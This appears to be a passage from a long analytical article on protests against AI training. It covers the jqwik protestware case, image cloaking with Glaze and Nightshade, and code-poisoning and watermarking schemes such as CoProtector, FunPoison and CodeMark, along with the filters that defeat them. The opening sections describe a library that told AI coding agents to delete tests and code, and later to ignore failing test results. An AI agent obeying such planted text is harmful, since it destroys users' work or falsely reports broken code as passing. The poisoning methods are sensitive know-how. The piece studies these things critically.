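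Moore, who had some sympathy with Link, recalled earlier maintainers who added destructive code for political reasons. He thought jqwik "just seems mean" by comparison, because it hid the message and probably affected more than jqwik itself. This comparison is too lenient on node-ipc, which overwrote files directly and gave its victims no chance to refuse.

Link did have public support. In its article, OSnews said that programmers who let an AI bring in code they don't understand have themselves to blame, and it welcomed more such protests. It also dismissed Batllet's comments as AI-generated, although a reader who went through them found them respectful and clear.

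### What Link changed, and what it cost him

By Friday 29 May, four days after the release, the project's website told users to stop using version 1.10.0. Its replacement, 1.10.1, swapped the deletion instruction for a message that agents must not use the library and should ignore its test results. The message was now visible by default, with a setting to hide it.

Snyk describes the new wording as non-destructive. It would not destroy files, but it could lead an agent to ignore failing tests, hand over broken code and report that all was well. The programmer would find that harder to notice than a missing folder.

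Link told Ars Technica that he was "getting threats from many sides" and would not comment further until he had seen a lawyer. A Hacker News commenter who had read his later post said Link acknowledged personal and professional consequences. Batllet dropped jqwik, saying a project could not depend on a maintainer willing to ship something destructive, and a co-maintainer of the standard Java driver for the PostgreSQL database said he would look for another testing tool. One programmer published a copy of jqwik with the message removed. Link may have welcomed some of these departures, since he had asked people using agents to go away.

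### How rare such protests are

There is no reliable figure for how common protestware is. The table lists the better-known cases and two in which the author only withdrew a package.

| Date | Package | Grievance | What the maintainer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | left-pad | A dispute with npm over a package name | Withdrew it, breaking other software |
| September 2019 | chef-sugar | The software company Chef's contract with US immigration enforcement | Withdrew it |
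| January 2022 | colors.js, faker.js | Unpaid use by large companies | Made them unusable |
| March 2022 | node-ipc | The war in Ukraine | Overwrote files, then left a message |
| Spring 2022 | es5-ext, event-source-polyfill, styled-components | The war in Ukraine | Displayed anti-war messages |
| May 2026 | jqwik | Generative AI | Told AI agents to delete tests and code |

These nine packages span ten years, and npm alone hosts more than two million packages. The list is certainly incomplete, because a protest in an obscure package may go unnoticed, but protestware would still be very unusual even if the true number were a hundred times higher. In the spring of 2022, when many maintainers shared the same grievance, protest messages were also more common than destructive code. Only jqwik's maintainer was protesting against AI.

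These cases also include only sabotage that people noticed. They would not include a maintainer who corrupted a package without announcing it or breaking any software, so the count is a rough guide to how common open sabotage is and a poor guide to secret sabotage.

### What carries over to training data

jqwik removes some of the doubt about motive. A respected author with a long-standing project was angry enough about AI to put a destructive instruction into it, knowing that users might leave. He reached that point in about half a year, starting from an essay. It would be hard to argue after this that open-source authors only ever talk about such things.

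These cases are weaker evidence that maintainers would poison training data. Link's line could work on the day he released it, and anyone running an agent could see whether it had. Poisoned code would take far longer to have an effect, the affected model might be one its author never uses, and the author's name would not appear in any log. That would defeat most of the purpose for Link, who described his act as openly communicated resistance.

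Link's message also had a different target from poisoning. He wanted to stop agents from using his library, and a message in the test output reaches them directly, but it doesn't affect a company that has already copied the source code. Poisoning would target the company more directly, but much of the harm would fall on programmers who rely on the finished model, so Batllet's objection would still apply.

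The jqwik line would be weak poison anyway. A model trained on that file might learn to reproduce the sentence, but one example among billions is unlikely to teach it to delete tests. The file might also never be collected. jqwik's Eclipse licence is a weak copyleft licence, and BigCode's rules for The Stack exclude copyleft code. BigCode also took only the latest revision of each project, and the destructive version was current for about four days. A crawler that visited once a year, at a random time, would have had roughly a one in ninety chance of finding it.

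Code planted to poison a model could take longer to discover than these sabotaged packages did. People caught colors.js because their programs hung, and jqwik because a strange sentence appeared in a log. Both packages had users who ran them constantly. Corrupted code that nobody runs would produce no such signs, and its author could leave it in a repository for years.

Security scanners would not necessarily help either. They generally look for suspicious behaviour such as unexpected network connections or disguised code, whereas jqwik printed a plain English sentence. Checks on where the package came from would have found nothing wrong, because the legitimate maintainer had released it through the usual process. A curator who trusts a project for its age and reputation could miss this kind of sabotage for the same reason.

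The threats and lost users could deter other maintainers from sabotage or lead them to hide it. Many will have concluded that sabotage isn't worth it, especially since even people who shared some of Link's concerns turned against him. A few may have concluded that his mistake was to do it under his own name, in a package people use. Poisoning training data would let them avoid both, if they were willing to protest without anyone knowing.

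## Glaze and Nightshade, the tools that cloak images

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs for artists who don't want image-generating models to learn from their pictures. A University of Chicago group led by the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng released Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in early 2024. Both programs cloak an image, which means changing it slightly so that people see little difference but a model learns the wrong thing from it.

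The artists who use these tools have much the same complaint as many open-source authors: they put their work online for people to look at, and companies trained models on it without asking. Bailey, the web author who considered sabotaging his own site, admired Nightshade. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described the Poison Fountain campaign, which offers corrupted code for crawlers to collect, as a much larger version of what artists were already doing. Foley (2026), in *This free font "poisons" AI*, also reports on ShieldFont, a typeface meant to pollute unauthorised training.

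CoProtector is older than either image tool, so programmers didn't get the idea of poisoning from artists. But Glaze and Nightshade were the first such tools to become popular.

### How Glaze protects a style

Glaze is a defence against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an image model on one artist's work so that it produces new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes as few as twenty downloaded works and less than 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card. Some customers may take the imitations instead of paying the artist.

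An image model converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that capture its content and style. Glaze looks for a small change to the picture that moves its features towards those of a different style. In symbols, it looks for the change δ that minimises

Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x′)), subject to |δ| < p,

where x is the original picture, x′ is the same picture redrawn in another style, Φ converts a picture into features, and p limits how visible the change may be. Because x and x′ show the same subject, most of the change goes into the style. The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks the same to people but resembles an abstract painting by Jackson Pollock to a model. Someone who trains on such portraits and asks for the artist's style gets something else.

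Shan and colleagues asked artists to compare imitations with the originals and judge whether the protection had worked. For models based on Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that anyone can download, the artists rated it successful over 93 percent of the time, compared with under 5 percent when the imitated artist had not used Glaze. The figure was still 87 percent when only a quarter of the pictures in the imitator's collection were cloaked. The artists counted an ugly or incoherent imitation as a success, which is reasonable because nobody would buy it.

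Shan and colleagues warned that a later technique might defeat existing Glaze cloaks. Established artists also already had years of unprotected work online.

### How Nightshade corrupts a subject

Glaze makes it harder to copy a particular artist's style. Nightshade is meant to damage the underlying model for everyone who uses it, by teaching it to associate a word with the wrong thing. If enough poisoned pictures of dogs enter the training data, a user who asks for a dog gets a cat.

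Poisoning can work even against a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that few of those pictures concern any one subject. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images, and found that more than 92 percent of the nouns in its captions each appeared with under 0.04 percent of the images. A poisoner who targets dogs therefore has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

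Putting the wrong captions on pictures took 500 to 1,000 examples to corrupt a model's images of a subject, and the visible mismatch made the attack easy to detect. Nightshade's pictures still look like what their captions describe, and about 100 were enough. With 50, the attack succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time.

The damage spread to related subjects. The table shows how often one poisoned version of Stable Diffusion failed to draw what the prompt described, as measured by an automatic classifier.

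| Subject of the prompt | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned subject | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Very close to it | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Close | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Distant | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models failed up to 8 percent of the time on this test, so distant subjects were unharmed. To ruin a whole model, Shan and colleagues had to poison many subjects at once. With 250 subjects and 100 images for each, the model did worse on two standard measures than an image generator from 2017. They added these 25,000 poisoned images to 100,000 clean ones, so one image in five was poisoned, a far larger share than anyone is likely to get into a commercial corpus.

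The figure of 100 images also depends on the size of the training set. Shan and colleagues obtained it by training a small model from scratch on a million images and by updating three existing models with 100,000 new images each. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed stayed at about 2 percent of the number of clean images related to the subject. Dragons and closely related subjects make up about 0.1 percent of LAION-Aesthetic, or some 624,000 images. If the 2 percent held at that scale, poisoning "dragon" would take about 12,500 images. That is too many for one illustrator, but a large community could supply them if enough members chose dragons.

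### How many artists use them

Before releasing Glaze, Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists, and over 88 percent wanted to use it. About 92 percent were willing to post pictures cloaked at the strength the group eventually chose, and nearly a third would have accepted changes that anyone could see. Many already watermarked their pictures or posted them at low resolution.

The sample probably leans towards artists who were already worried. The researchers recruited through professional networks, including the Concept Art Association, which had raised more than $200,000 to fight AI art. But not all the respondents opposed the technology. Several were most upset about the lack of permission or payment, and one would have had "no problem" with AI art if companies had asked artists and paid them.

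Many artists downloaded Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze had more than 740,000 downloads in about its first three months. Zhao told the University of Chicago Magazine that it had reached five million in 21 months, and the magazine later put the count at almost seven million. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in five days, and DevX's *University of Chicago lab protects artists* gives a later total of over 1.6 million. By mid-2025 the two together had reached 8.8 million, according to the website of LightShed, a research project on defeating the tools. The Glaze project was still offering Glaze, by then in version 2.2, in November 2026.

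The download count overstates the number of regular users, because somebody who installs three versions may count three times, and somebody who tries the program once and dislikes the result still counts. Even if only one download in a hundred represented a person who regularly cloaks pictures, that would be 88,000 people, far more than joined the Stack Overflow protest or had their code removed from The Stack.

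Part of the difference must be that artists can cloak their work so easily. Glaze takes a few minutes per picture on an ordinary computer, and the picture remains fit to show to clients. Most of these artists also chose the protective tool, Glaze, over the destructive one, Nightshade. Nightshade came out later, which accounts for some of the gap, but judging by the downloads, wanting to protect one's own work seems much more common than wanting to damage a model. So the nearly nine million downloads are not a count of artists who want to sabotage models.

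### The studies that defeated them

Other researchers soon reported ways around Glaze. The Chicago group disputed the first prominent one, IMPRESS. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran its code and found several limitations, which they describe in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) posed a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained one model on unprotected pictures and another on protected pictures after trying to overcome the protection. They then showed people pairs of images, one from each model, and asked which was better. People would choose the image from the model trained on protected art about half the time if the protection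 did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

With the most effective countermeasure, people chose the model trained on protected art more than 40 percent of the time for the median artist with each of the three tools, close to the 50 percent expected with no protection. Results were similar for famous artists and those barely represented in the original model's training data. Even when Hönig and colleagues didn't try to get round Glaze and only used a different standard training program, people preferred the imitation from protected art in 30 percent of cases. They calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10 percent.

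Hönig and colleagues used paid online workers as judges, while Glaze's judges were artists, who may notice faults that others miss. The researchers had wanted artists too, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in tools they relied on. The choice of judges matters less than it seems, because an illustrator's customers are mostly not artists. Protection also varied a good deal between artists, who have no way of checking how well it works for them.

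The Glaze team confirmed that the attack significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on the second, and released version 2.1 in response. They said the attack often spoiled the picture, particularly faces and textured or high-contrast art. They also objected to what they took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They argued that people are better off with virus scanners and spam filters even though those are imperfect too.

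The comparison with virus scanners is imperfect because an updated scanner protects the same computer from then on, but an updated Glaze can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded. An imitator can keep a cloaked picture and wait for a better attack. This matters most to artists who would have kept their work offline without Glaze. For artists who have to post pictures anyway to get commissions, deterring a few lazy imitators is worth the few minutes that cloaking takes, as long as they don't expect much more from it.

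Shan and colleagues tested several filters against their own tool, Nightshade. The better ones caught just under half of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean ones. In their tests of *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade's images without flagging any clean ones. They could also remove the poison, and a single detector worked on several tools, including Glaze. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers, told the University of Cambridge that they saw the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses" and hoped it would lead to better tools for artists.

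*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models now strip a wide range of cloaks, and do it better than attacks designed for the purpose. The companies that artists want to keep out are also the most likely to own good image models. This weakens cloaking in general, and the problem will probably get worse as the models improve.

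### Effects on models in public use

Shan and colleagues measured Nightshade's effects on models that they had trained or updated themselves. Their results show that the method can work, but not whether it has harmed any model that the public uses. An outsider would find that hard to establish, because a commercial model may draw dragons badly for reasons other than poisoned training images, and its developer is unlikely to publish the images it was trained on. The group told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper, so those companies had time to prepare.

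### Why the idea transfers poorly to code

A picture 512 pixels square contains 786,432 colour values, three for each pixel. Cloaking depends on a program being able to shift most of them slightly without anyone noticing. Code can't be shifted slightly in the same way. If the date library's maintainer changes one character in the rule for leap years, the library will give wrong dates.

Some parts of a program can change without affecting what it does, such as the spacing, the comments and the names of variables. But programmers read the code, and a strange comment or a misleading name is easier to notice than a slightly altered pixel. Spacing is an even worse hiding place, because programmers routinely run formatters, which rewrite code in a standard layout. A company could run a formatter on every file in its corpus without changing what any program does. By contrast, removing a cloak from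 an image often removes some of the art too, according to the Glaze team.

Another difference is that people run code but only look at pictures. An artist can publish the cloaked version of an image, keep the clean one at home and sell prints from it. The date library's maintainer has no such option, because its users run the same published code that crawlers collect. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Zhao compared the tool to putting hot sauce in a lunch that keeps getting stolen. An open-source maintainer who poisoned published code would also be giving it to the thousands of people invited to use it.

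Those users are also a check on the code. Contributors review changes to the date library, and its tests fail if it starts returning wrong dates. A company could run the same tests. Pictures have no real equivalent. Software that checks whether a caption fits an image was one of the filters that missed more than half of Nightshade's pictures. Code is easier to check, but running the tests of millions of projects would be a huge job, and many projects have few tests or none.

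Image models and code models also differ in what they produce. Shan and colleagues argued that Glaze can work even when a cloak has only a small effect, because an image model's output varies continuously. A slight shift in how the model represents a style makes every picture slightly wrong, which may be enough to make the imitation worthless. A code model chooses one token at a time from a fixed list. If it always picks the most likely token, poisoning that lowers the correct token's probability from 90 to 80 percent doesn't change its output. A poisoner would have to lower that probability much further to change the code.

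The argument from scarcity may carry over to code better. Training data contains few examples of any one obscure library, just as it contains few pictures of an obscure subject, so a small amount of bad code about that library could have a large effect on what a model learns about it. But maintainers have the most influence over their own libraries. If the date library's maintainer succeeded, the bad answers would mostly go to programmers trying to use that library.

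This doesn't rule out poisoning code. A wrong program can look sensible, and researchers have designed CoProtector and a similar scheme, FunPoison, specifically for code. But they can't simply reuse the method that Glaze and Nightshade use to cloak images.

### Deterrence

Nightshade's developers want to encourage companies to license images by making it more expensive to scrape them without permission. This strategy doesn't depend on making invisible changes to pixels. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade for use against companies that ignore requests not to scrape. Such a company has to pay for screening, lose some good data that it discards by mistake, and accept some risk of damage from poisoned images it misses. Once those costs together exceed the price of a licence, the company should prefer to buy one.

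This part does apply to code, because a company can't tell in advance which authors are angry. Even a few known cases of poisoning might lead it to check every repository more carefully. Checking could also take more work per file than it does for pictures. LightShed detects Nightshade's images with little effort and nearly perfect accuracy, whereas finding a subtle error in a program may require running it.

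Deterrence works only if a company can avoid the penalty by behaving well. A company that trains on pictures can buy a licence or respect an artist's request not to use them. Open-source authors have already let everyone copy their code, and they have no agreed way to object to training. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with them wouldn't know whose code to leave out. It would face the same risk of poisoning whether or not it tried, so it has no reason to try.

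Shan and colleagues argued that even a detected poison does some good, because a company that throws the picture away has stopped training on it. That is enough for an artist who only wanted to be left out. But the company can instead use LightShed to restore the picture. Restoring the original may be even easier with code. The date library's repository keeps every earlier version, so a company that spots a bad change can usually train on the version before it.

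Many artists know that the tools are a stopgap. The artist Zakuga told Scientific American that she would keep using both for as long as she could, because "it's the best solution we have now". In the same article, Zhao and Zheng agreed that protecting artists in the long run would require clearer copyright law.

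## CoProtector and FunPoison, two proposals to protect code by poisoning it

Nightshade's developers wanted to make it expensive to ignore artists' objections, but open-source authors have no agreed way to object to training on their code. Academic researchers proposed one, CoProtector, in 2021, a few months after GitHub previewed Copilot. Authors would label their repositories as off limits for training and add poisoned code to damage the models of any company that ignored the label. FunPoison, from 2026, poisons code in a way that lets it still run normally. Both are proposals on behalf of people who object to training, and their developers tested them in the laboratory.

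### What CoProtector does

*CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2022) gave two reasons for keeping public code out of training. Companies were training commercial models on copyleft code against its authors' wishes, which the researchers considered unethical even if it was legal. Models were also learning from outdated, buggy or unfinished projects, because crawlers collect them despite warnings in their documentation. So even a maintainer with no grudge against AI might want to keep an old, insecure project out of a corpus.

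Sun and colleagues expected companies to ignore an author's notice on its own, because ignoring it would carry no penalty and nobody could prove they had done so. CoProtector therefore adds untargeted poison as a penalty and a dataset watermark as evidence. Authors can use either or both.

The tool copies functions from the author's project, damages the copies and stores them in extra files. For example, some copies get meaningless names and others get comments that contradict the code. The working files don't change, so the date library would still return correct dates. A small file that crawlers can read marks the repository as poisoned, and a line in the documentation warns people not to read or run the oddly named files. The author doesn't say where those files are.

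Sun and colleagues also wanted a central supervisor to track the amount of poison across open-source projects. If it fell too low, the supervisor would create repositories containing only poison. These are hard to justify as self-defence, because the supervisor would make them from other people's permissively licensed code. They would therefore protect nobody's work and would only make the corpus worse for companies that ignored labels.

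Authors could also bluff by labelling a repository as poisoned without adding any poison. This takes almost no effort and works as long as companies believe the labels. But if most authors bluffed, a company could ignore the labels at little risk. A bluffing author would also have no watermark to use as evidence.

### How much it lowered quality

Sun and colleagues tested CoProtector on three tasks in Java: writing code from a description, finding code that matches a query, and summarising code in a sentence. For each task, they trained a small model on 394,471 functions and their comments from CodeSearchNet, a public dataset. They added poisoned examples to this data, in amounts from 0.1 to 100 percent of its size. "Ten percent poison" therefore means that about one example in eleven is poisoned, and the model still learns from every clean one.

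In the code-search test, a model got 1 point if the right function came first in its results, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. With 10 percent poison, the most damaging of CoProtector's four methods lowered the average score by 7.3 percent. The other three lowered it by 1.1, 3.1 and 3.6 percent. When there was as much poison as clean data, the losses ranged from about 14 to 38 percent.

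Some of the smaller losses may be noise. The watermark isn't meant to lower quality, but models trained with only the watermark did 1.4 percent worse on average across the three tasks at a dose of 0.1 percent, and 0.5 percent worse at a dose of 1 percent. If chance can produce differences of that size, a loss of 1.1 percent is weak evidence of harm. The 7.3 percent loss is probably real, but it would only lower the clean model's score from about 0.38 to 0.35, and many users wouldn't notice.

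The code-writing model also scored worse, but the score measured how closely its output overlapped with a reference answer, not whether its programs worked.

### How the watermark test works

An author who suspects a model can test it just by asking it questions. The author asks a set of ordinary questions and notes whether the marker appears in each answer, then asks the same questions with the trigger added. A model that never saw the watermark should produce the marker about equally often both times, usually never. If the marker appears in 1 of 250 answers without the trigger and in 40 of 250 with it, the model has almost certainly learned to connect the trigger to the marker.

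Less obvious cases need a statistical test. Sun and colleagues used a t-test, which calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if the trigger made no difference. They counted a probability of 5 percent or less as a detection. When watermarked examples equalled 0.1 or 1 percent of the clean data, the test detected the watermark within 500 questions on all three tasks, and in many cases within ten.

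To the researchers' surprise, adding more watermarked data sometimes made detection harder. When they added at least half as much watermarked data as clean data, the code-writing model began to produce the marker even without the trigger, so its outputs with and without the trigger were harder to tell apart.

A 5 percent threshold is too loose for accusing a company. Someone who tested twenty innocent models would expect to accuse one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PuzzleMark*, also object that the t-test assumes measurements follow a bell curve, which yes-or-no answers don't. They prefer Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts. With hundreds of answers the two tests should usually agree, but the choice matters more for a claim based on ten.

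### Filtering out CoProtector

Sun and colleagues tried to remove their own poison with two established detectors, activation clustering and spectral signature, which look for examples that a trained model represents unusually. They report that at least 36.8 percent of what the detectors discarded was clean, although one result they list is 33 percent. When they added less than 1 percent poison, more than 89 percent of the discarded examples were clean. Much of that is unavoidable, because when nearly all the data is clean, even a decent filter will discard more clean examples than poisoned ones. But activation clustering did worse than a decent filter would, discarding 49.2 percent of a dataset that contained no poison.

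Filtering the poisoned data hurt code search more than leaving the poison in. With 10 percent poison in the data, code search got 7.3 percent worse without filtering, 8.2 percent worse with spectral signature filtering, and 34.9 percent worse with activation clustering. The researchers concluded that a company would do better to skip the labelled repositories. But the company could also train on them without filtering and accept the loss, which would be very small if little of its corpus was poisoned.

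Later work weakens the claim that filtering is too burdensome, at least for the watermark. In *DeCoMa*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a filter that looks for pairs of code patterns that appear together suspiciously often. It found every example that carried a CoProtector watermark, and took only 17 minutes to process a dataset of 450,000 functions. It also wrongly flagged about 37 percent of the clean examples. Sun and colleagues' similar figure of 36.8 percent is instead the share of discarded data that was clean.

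The model lost over a third of the clean data but scored almost the same as one trained on the full clean dataset. So a company with plenty of code could use a filter that also discards a lot of clean code. Huang and colleagues later confirmed that DeCoMa caught all of CoProtector's watermarked examples. They found that KillBadCode, a filter that looks for words that make code read unnaturally, caught them all too. Neither study tested the poison meant to lower quality.

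### FunPoison

CoProtector's damaged functions are also easy to spot because most of them don't compile. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that three of CoProtector's four methods left almost no code that would compile. The fourth changes only the comments. Few of The Stack's Python files fail to compile, so a large batch of broken files would stand out.

They designed FunPoison to avoid this. It adds code to a function without changing what the function does, so the program still compiles and gives the same results. But a model in training learns to predict every token, including the unnecessary ones. Exact copies of the poisoned functions would still work, but a model that picks up the habit of adding unnecessary code may introduce errors when it writes something new.

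Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small, publicly available code model, on 100,000 Java functions from CodeSearchNet and tested it on a Java version of HumanEval's 164 problems. Its pass@1, the share of problems it solves on the first attempt, was 0.31 before fine-tuning. It rose to 0.38 after fine-tuning on clean functions, but fell to 0.20 when FunPoison had altered 10 percent of the functions.

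| Model and test | Pass@1 before fine-tuning | After clean data | After data with 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, Java HumanEval | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| CodeLlama-7B, Java HumanEval | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, Java HumanEval | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

MBPP is another set of short programming problems. The poison had less effect on the two CodeLlama models, which are larger. It only kept CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, from improving as it would have on clean data. The result was similar for a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when the researchers used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The largest effects were in one of the smallest models, but four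 or five models aren't enough to show that size protects a model.

A control experiment suggests that the odd code's presence alone doesn't do harm. When the researchers added the same material in a different way, again to 10 percent of the functions, pass@1 stayed at 0.38.

The same study found that CoProtector barely worked on code generation unless all the training data was poisoned. Below that level, its three methods for damaging code had no noticeable effect, and reversing the meaning of comments had no significant effect at any level. In some settings, a model trained on partly poisoned data did better than one trained on clean data. CoProtector's 7.3 percent loss came from a code-search model trained from scratch, so the two results don't directly conflict. DeepSeek-Coder had already learned a lot of Java in pretraining, so even 50,000 garbled functions, half the training data, may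 not have been enough to hurt its performance.

### Whether the poisoned code still works

Xiao and colleagues ran 984 poisoned programs, six for each of the 164 test problems. All compiled and behaved like the originals. They took 2.3 percent longer to run on average, but the worst-affected took about 25 percent longer, which could matter in code that runs millions of times a day.

The researchers also poisoned 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The library still passed all 57,764 of its tests. A company that runs a library's tests can catch a date library that returns wrong dates, but it would not catch FunPoison that way.

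People might notice the added lines, which do nothing useful, and anyone reviewing a change to the date library could reasonably ask what they were for. The detection experiments used only software, so they don't show how often a reviewer would object. A maintainer who works alone wouldn't have to justify the lines to anyone, but would still have to work with the cluttered code.

### Filtering out FunPoison

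The filters did worse against FunPoison than DeCoMa and KillBadCode did against CoProtector's watermark. The table gives the results for data with 10 percent of the functions poisoned.

| Filter | Poisoned functions removed | Clean functions removed by mistake | Poison in the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signature | 17% | 6% | 8.9% |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 7.9% |
| DeCoMa | 54% | 43% | 8.2% |
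| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 5.1% |

Activation clustering halved the share of poison but discarded about 45 percent of the whole dataset. DeCoMa removed more than half of the poisoned functions but barely changed their share of the dataset, because it removed almost as large a proportion of the clean ones. When the researchers retrained the model on data filtered with KillBadCode or DeCoMa, it still did worse than before fine-tuning.

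Automatic formatting didn't remove the poison. CodeQL, a tool that checks code for common mistakes, gave the same warnings for clean and poisoned programs. The researchers also asked two language models to rewrite 500 poisoned functions, and GPT-4 removed the poison from only 6 percent of them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far better at reading code. A large company could probably remove more of the poison now, but rewriting an entire corpus would still be expensive.

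The test against a better-informed opponent is less convincing. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of clean and poisoned functions, and it flagged all the clean ones as poisoned. Its accuracy was 10.39 percent, which is worse than random guessing, so the result probably reflects the classifier's weakness more than the difficulty of recognising the poison. Some of the same researchers developed DeCoMa, so they know the filters well, but tests by independent researchers would be stronger evidence.

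The poisoned model's output could also reveal the poisoning. In 820 answers from models trained on data with 10 percent poison, the researchers counted traces of the added patterns 785 times, and 755 of those were in answers that failed. A developer who read a few dozen answers would see the same kind of clutter repeatedly and could then search the training data for it.

The developer may not even need to find the poison. It would normally test a fine-tuned model before release, and a fall in pass@1 from 0.31 to 0.20 would be hard to miss. The developer could then go back to the original model, losing the cost of a training run. That loss may be enough to deter a small firm, but it wouldn't harm the firm's customers or its existing product.

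### The ten percent problem

Both sets of experiments used datasets of a few hundred thousand functions at most, and the researchers could poison any share of them. An author who poisons a public repository has no control over the rest of the corpus. StarCoder2-15B was trained on 913 billion distinct tokens. Poisoning ten percent of them would take about 91 billion tokens, as much text as 450,000 projects the size of the date library. Even CoProtector's smallest watermark dose, 0.1 percent, would take more than 4,500 such projects.

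Large numbers of authors would have to take part, so Sun and colleagues proposed a supervisor and repositories full of poisoned code. Few authors had their code removed from The Stack, even though removal takes far less effort than poisoning a project.

FunPoison sometimes worked at lower doses. With 1 percent poison, StarCoderBase-1B, an older BigCode model, gained almost nothing from fine-tuning. But 1 percent of StarCoder2's training data is still 9 billion tokens.

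A single author could have more influence over a small, specialised dataset. If a company fine-tuned a model only on code that handles dates, one popular library might well supply a tenth of the examples. That is closer to the situation Xiao and colleagues had in mind, in which an owner publishes a whole dataset and wants to stop others from fine-tuning on it.

They did not test pretraining from scratch and describe the effect there as an open question. The poison could have a stronger effect because the model would have no earlier knowledge of Java to rely on, or a weaker one because it would see far more clean code. There is little evidence about other kinds of programming task apart from FunPoison's results on MBPP, which the researchers also count as code generation. Both proposals were tried only on Java.

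### Open notice or secrecy

CoProtector depends on the author announcing the poison. Sun and colleagues wrote that without a notice, poisoned repositories would become "an immoral malicious attack on all the code models". They criticised an earlier scheme for protecting images because it gave no clear warning and could contaminate innocent public datasets.

Authors who poison their code have a strong reason to give notice, because it lets companies, volunteers and university groups that respect their wishes avoid the damage. Secret poison affects everyone who collects it, including BigCode, which removes code when authors ask. It may hurt such groups more than the companies that authors resent, because the groups have less money for cleaning and testing.

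Announcing the poison makes it easier to avoid, which suits an author who only wanted their code left out of training data but not one who wanted revenge. A less scrupulous company could also use the notice to find the last version from before the maintainer added it, and train on that.

An author can announce that a project contains poison without saying what it looks like or where it is, as CoProtector does. *DuCodeMark* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping such details private for watermarks. Someone who knows the pattern could remove a watermark, or plant a fake one in another person's dataset and then accuse a company of using it.

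Xiao and colleagues set stricter limits on FunPoison than CoProtector's developers set on their tool. They want owners to disclose the poison in the documentation or licence and to give authorised users a clean copy. They do not recommend using it by default in collaborative open-source projects or in datasets meant for unrestricted training. These limits would exclude most of the authors who complain about Copilot. The date library, for example, has only one public version, and its MIT licence lets people use it for almost anything.

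The software does not enforce these limits. The researchers have published FunPoison's code and acknowledge that the same method could disrupt legitimate training. An angry maintainer might pay more attention to the results than to the ethics section. The 10 percent share is a bigger obstacle for that person than any disclosure rule.

### Watermarks without the poison

Four of CoProtector's five authors soon moved on to watermarks that do no damage, described in *CodeMark* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023). Programmers can often write the same instruction in two ways. For instance, "a += 1" and "a = a + 1" both add one to a. If a dataset's owner consistently pairs one unusual choice with another, a model trained on the dataset may learn the pairing, and the owner can test for it later. The watermarks don't change what any program does, and the models' scores fell by an average of only 0.6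 percent.

CodeMark was also much harder to spot. The researchers showed short pieces of code to 22 developers and asked which looked suspicious. Before learning about watermarks, the developers flagged 44 percent of the CoProtector examples, 28 percent of the ordinary ones and 16 percent of those with CodeMark. After learning how both methods worked, they flagged 71 percent of the CoProtector examples but still only 16 percent of those with CodeMark.

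Software was better at finding it, and DeCoMa detected virtually all of CodeMark's examples. PuzzleMark, which Huang and colleagues developed in response, has held up better so far. They correctly identified all 18 models they had trained on watermarked data and flagged none of the unmarked ones. The best filter for each language found only about 30 percent of the marked functions on average.

DuCodeMark is only partly harmless. It combines a watermark with a small amount of poison, about 0.8 percent of the dataset in one experiment, which has little effect while the watermark is present. If somebody filters the watermark out, the poison starts to work. In one test, pass@1 on the kinds of function the poison targets fell from 32 percent to under 4 percent. Chen and colleagues tested only 14 such functions, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. A bigger objection is that people clean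 data for ordinary reasons, so a researcher who removed the watermark by accident would get the same punishment as a thief.

Most of these watermarks suit the owner of a large dataset better than the author of one project. When Chen and colleagues mixed their marked data with other code, they could still detect DuCodeMark when the marked data made up 50 percent of the mix, but at 20 percent three of their four tests failed. Some of CodeMark's marks also disappeared when only 10 or 20 percent of the data had been through the marking process.

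A random string of characters may work better for a single author. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied hashes that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, a public language model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect a hash if it occurred at least 90 times. Larger datasets weaken the signal, but larger models strengthen it. One prolific maintainer could publish a hash 90 times, but could not produce 91 billion tokens.

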